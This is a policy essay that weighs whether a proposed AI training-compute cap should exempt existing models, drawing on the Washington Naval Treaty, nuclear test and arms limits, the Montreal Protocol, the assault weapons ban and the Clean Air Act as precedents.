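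Japan saved a ship of 33,800 tons from scrapping. In response, the United States completed two more ships of about 32,600 tons each, and Britain built two new ones of up to 35,000 tons each during what was meant to be a ten-year break in building. The two countries gained about 135,000 tons but scrapped six older ships totalling 131,500 tons in exchange, so their tonnage hardly rose. However, the new ships were much better than the ones they replaced. According to the National Library of New Zealand's *Smaller Navies*, a press report of the time, New Zealand's delegate was delighted that Britain could now build two modern ships "which she would have had no right to before".

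Negotiators of a compute cap could face the same problem. If one state insisted on keeping a model it had just finished, the others might each demand one last large training run to match it. The exemption would then increase the number of strong models before the cap took effect.

### What owners did with the ships they kept

The treaty also limited improvements to the ships it let countries keep, much as the MIRI draft limits post-training. Countries could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship. With a few exceptions, they could not change the side armour, or the size, number or general type of mounting of the main guns.

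Navies soon tested these limits. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) describes a dispute over whether navies could alter old guns to point higher and so fire further. The Americans first read the treaty as forbidding this, but the British did not, and the Americans later adopted the British reading. The United States also claimed the 3,000-ton allowance for two aircraft carriers it was converting from unfinished battlecruisers. Each came to 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit.

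Japan went further when it rebuilt Mutsu between 1934 and 1936, while the treaty was still in force. The rebuild added more than 7,000 tonnes at full load. Even without the extra fuel, the increase was over twice the allowance. Japan also fitted better-armoured turrets from battleships it had never finished. The new turrets increased the range of the main guns from about 30 to 38 kilometres.

The exemption at least had a timetable. Owners could replace a ship twenty years after completing it and had to scrap the old one when they did. The treaty's schedule for Japan, which ibiblio reproduces, has Mutsu being scrapped in 1942. Everyone therefore knew in 1922 roughly when the newest spared ships would be scrapped, whereas the MIRI draft sets no date for any model. But the timetable depended on replacements being built. In the 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval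 Armament*, which NavWeaps reproduces, the powers agreed to lay down none from 1931 to 1936, so the ships they still had mattered for longer.

A German battleship sank Hood in 1941, and Mutsu blew up at anchor in 1943. By then aircraft carriers had surpassed both ships. The treaty had helped bring this about by limiting battleships while leaving navies room to develop carriers. A cap on training compute could similarly push developers towards better harnesses and more inference.

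### Why Japan left

For about a decade, the limit on capital ships largely held. The U.S. Naval Institute's history of the treaties reports that navies scrapped their ships exactly as directed and that governments cut their defence budgets. Competition moved to cruisers, for which the treaty limited the size of each ship but not the number. Japan also cheated on tonnage. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30% by reporting a false draught (the depth of hull under water), but that a larger excess would start to show.

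Japan walked out of talks on a new treaty in January 1936, and the limits lapsed at the end of the year. It left over the 5:5:3 ratio, not over Hood. The ratio allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five that Britain or the United States had. One Japanese admiral had sworn in 1922 that "war with America starts today". By 1935 his faction controlled the navy, and Japan demanded the same upper limit as everyone else. Britain and the United States refused, and by then they no longer thought the treaties essential to their security.

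This partly supports the objection that countries stop accepting an unequal limit when it leaves them worse off. But the resentment was about being ranked permanently below the others, and no one seems to have minded much about a single oversized ship. A compute cap that exempted a few models in many countries might therefore cause less trouble than one that left all the strong models in two countries.

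### Nuclear limits that let the threat grow

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited nuclear tests but not the weapons themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to set off underground explosions of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The American Titan II missile, whose warhead had a yield of about nine megatons, sixty times the limit, stayed in service until 1987. The United States could also introduce new weapons above the limit, such as the B83 bomb, which entered service in 1983 with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons. Its designers could test it at reduced yield and use what they knew from earlier weapons.

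The limit also did not take effect until 31 March 1976, twenty-one months after the signing, which left time for a rush of large tests. In the first three months of 1976, the United States set off several explosions of more than 150 kilotons, the last in mid-March.

Both governments said they would observe the limit, although the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it. They estimated the yields of Soviet tests from ground shaking measured at a distance, but explosions of different yields can produce the same shaking in different kinds of rock. States that disagree over whether a training run used 10^24 FLOP would at least have records of chip use to check.

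SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, is a more worrying precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop building new silos for intercontinental missiles for five years and capped the number of missile tubes on submarines. The United States kept its 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union kept about 1,600. The limit was easy to check because each country could count the other's launchers by satellite. But the agreement let both sides put newer missiles into existing launchers and did not limit the number of warheads per missile.

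The United States had already started to make use of this. Its Minuteman III missile, first deployed in 1970, carried three warheads that could each hit a different target. By 1975 it had replaced older single-warhead missiles in 550 silos. These still counted as 550 launchers under the agreement, but they now held 1,650 warheads. The increase was even larger on submarines, because the new Poseidon missile usually carried about ten warheads. The Soviet Union followed with its own multiple-warhead missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate SALT I, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of such missiles more carefully.

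Both countries observed SALT I's limit on launchers, even after it expired in 1977, but this did not limit the danger because the agreement did not cap the number of warheads. An exempt AI model could likewise become more dangerous, because the MIRI draft limits its post-training but not its harness or inference.

### The argument over a nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to the *Call*, the two countries together had 50,000 nuclear weapons and planned to build over 20,000 more in the next decade. A freeze would have prevented the planned weapons from being built but left the existing ones in place.

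President Ronald Reagan objected to the freeze for reasons similar to those critics might raise against exempting existing AI models. In a March 1983 speech, he argued that a freeze at current levels would reward the Soviet Union for its build-up and leave ageing American forces vulnerable. He also thought it would remove any Soviet incentive to negotiate reductions. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner proposed a freeze too, but only at equal and sharply reduced levels. Forsberg's supporters replied that the two sides should freeze first and reduce afterwards, because the weapons then in development would make war more likely. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, and the build-up continued.

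Reagan's point about incentives applies best to AI. A company that is allowed to keep its strongest model while nobody else is allowed to train a better one has little reason to agree to give it up. Jackson and Warner's answer would be to negotiate the model's withdrawal and the cap together, while the company still wants something from the talks. The talks could then take years, with training continuing in the meantime.

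Large reductions followed under START I, which the two countries signed in 1991. It limited each to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. According to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, START I required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power and the Soviet economy had declined by then, so the reductions don't prove that Reagan was right to reject a freeze. No one can tell whether a freeze in 1983 would have delayed the agreement or brought it forward.

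START I shows that governments can cut a stock of weapons that an earlier limit left in place, but that doing so may take decades. The negotiations lasted nine years, with interruptions. The treaty entered into force in 1994, and the two sides completed the reductions in 2001, twenty-nine years after SALT I. Each side could still keep thousands of warheads. This precedent should not reassure someone who would accept the risk from existing AI models for five years but not for thirty.

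### Old refrigerators and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for limiting new production while leaving existing equipment in place. In the 1980s, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. These gases destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The 1987 Protocol first froze and then reduced the production and consumption of CFCs. Governments later tightened it, requiring rich countries to end production by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, and developing countries by 2010.

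Owners could keep their old refrigerators and have them refilled with recycled CFCs. When those refrigerators broke, owners bought new ones that used other chemicals and cooled just as well. The limit has largely held, and a United Nations-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would recover to its 1980 level around 2066.

The exemption allowed further emissions, because old equipment and foams leak. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone layer and climate*, estimated that the remaining stock could delay the recovery of the ozone hole by about six years. Governments might have avoided some of this delay by collecting and destroying the gas. Still, a six-year delay in a recovery that takes most of a century is a small sacrifice for a treaty that every country joined.

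The old machines also created a market for illegal new production. In the mid-1990s, many Americans had cars whose air conditioners still needed CFCs, and smugglers brought in newly made gas, often with papers that described it as recycled. A developer could similarly train an above-cap model after the treaty and pass it off as an old one. Scientists could independently check for illegal CFC production by measuring the gas in the air, but illegal models can't be detected that way. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, other researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

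### Guns and power plants that outlasted the rules

The American assault weapons ban left a large stock of existing weapons in place and lasted only ten years. From September 1994, federal law prohibited the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns, and of magazines that held more than ten rounds. People could keep or sell the ones they already had.

*Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (Roth and Koper, 1999) found that manufacturers, anticipating the ban, produced more than an extra year's normal supply of the banned guns and their legal substitutes in 1994. Prices rose by more than 50% before the ban, then fell almost to their old level because the market was so well stocked. Together with the nuclear tests of early 1976, this is good evidence that people rush to beat a cut-off date they know in advance.

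Christopher Koper evaluated the law again in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004). When the ban took effect, Americans owned about 1.5 million assault weapons, and about 25 million guns had large magazines. Importers could still bring in magazines made abroad before the ban, and nearly five million arrived by 2000. In the six cities Koper examined, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by 17% to 72%, but criminals used other guns with large magazines as often as before, at least through the late 1990s. He could not credit the ban with any of the recent fall in gun violence. He wrote that its effects would appear only gradually because existing weapons and magazines were exempt. The law expired before those effects could be measured.

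A temporary compute cap could fail in the same way. If the danger comes mainly from models that already exist, a five-year cap on new training would end with nearly all of them still in use. But if it comes mainly from models nobody has trained yet, the comparison doesn't hold, because the gun law tried to reduce a harm that was already happening, while the cap is meant to prevent a new one.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 better shows how exempting existing equipment affects its owners' plans. New coal-fired power plants had to meet federal pollution standards, but most old ones did not unless their owners substantially modified them. Congress expected the old plants to close within a few decades. Many ran much longer, partly because the rules made a new plant more expensive than an old one.

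In *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), the economist Robert Stavins examines rules that are stricter for new plants than for existing ones. He explains that governments like these rules because adding equipment to an old plant costs more than building it into a new one, owners think it unfair to change the rules after they have invested, and only existing plants have lobbyists. But he argues that the rules slow replacement by giving owners a reason to keep old plants running. Under some conditions, pollution can end up higher than with no rule at all.

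Utilities then repaired and upgraded their old plants, and disputed with the government whether this was routine maintenance or a modification that triggered the new standards. In 1999 the government sued several of them. Congress had already taken a simpler approach to one pollutant in 1990, capping total sulphur dioxide from power plants at about half the 1980 level and letting the owners trade permits. The cap covered both old and new plants, and emissions fell below it, so the exemption could still be corrected after two decades. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on what people do with models, such as Aguirre's limit on running speed.

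### Copying, wear and replacement

AI models are easier to copy than weapons, equipment or plants. The Washington Treaty exempted 70 ships, and the gun law exempted a large but finite number of rifles. An exempt AI model is more like a design, because its owner can run as many copies as there are chips to run them on. A comparable exemption in the Washington Treaty would have let Britain build as many copies of HMS Hood as it could crew. As factories make more chips, the risk from an exempt model could grow every year, even if nobody improves the model.

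The Montreal Protocol could let people keep their existing refrigerators because refrigerators eventually break, but AI models don't wear out. When the chips running a model fail, its owner can load the same parameters onto new ones. A model's knowledge does go out of date, although a search tool or a little post-training can fix much of that. Drafters of a compute cap therefore can't rely on exempt models falling out of use over time.

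New models may overtake existing ones, however. People gave up CFC refrigerators without much complaint because the new ones were as good, but they kept old power plants because new ones cost more. Whether owners would give up old AI models depends on whether research continues. If it does, new models under the cap would probably catch up within a few years, and owners would drop the old ones voluntarily.

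If a treaty restricts research, as the MIRI draft does, owners have the same reason to keep old models as the utilities had to keep old plants. The better the restriction worked, the more the treaty would need to set an end date for old models, as the Washington Treaty did for Mutsu.

### MIRI's precedents

In the annotated draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, MIRI cites the Washington Treaty and START I as precedents for setting a threshold below the current maximum. Both treaties required states to scrap weapons they already had, but MIRI's draft lets existing models stay in use.

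These precedents also support the low limit less than they appear to. The Washington Naval Treaty's 35,000-ton limit on a single ship most resembles a limit on a single training run, but 69 of the 70 ships that navies kept were already under it. Navies had to scrap ships because the treaty named the ones they could keep and limited each fleet's total tonnage. START I also limited totals. A cap of 10^24 FLOP on new models would be far below the training compute of dozens of existing models that it allowed to remain. Neither treaty set a limit on new weapons that was far below dozens of the old ones it allowed.

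The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which MIRI also cites, is a much closer precedent. It limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and left larger warheads in service. MIRI claims only that the treaty at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads, and the B83 suggests that this caution is right. A compute cap should work better, because building a large model requires training it, whereas a country can build a bomb without ever testing it at full power.

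The Washington Treaty's scrapping rules would be hard to copy for open-weight models, since inspectors could find every battleship but not every copy of R1. For closed models, the treaty is still a precedent against exempting existing models, because rival powers agreed to give up their own newest ships in the same agreement that limited future ones.

The closest precedent for exempting things by date is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which MIRI uses for other purposes. The treaty, in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other state that joined had to promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. This rule is very unequal, and the treaty also let the five keep adding to their stocks, despite their promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

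The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for decades, which shows that a rule that spares whoever is ahead doesn't always lose people's respect. MIRI notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and that North Korea did so after leaving, but that the treaty is still generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states. Members without weapons received help with civilian nuclear power, and some had the protection of a nuclear ally. Scher and colleagues want to offer similar benefits to states that join their proposed AI agreement. Four exceptions would be harder to accept under that agreement, because they think a single superintelligence, built by anyone, could kill everyone.
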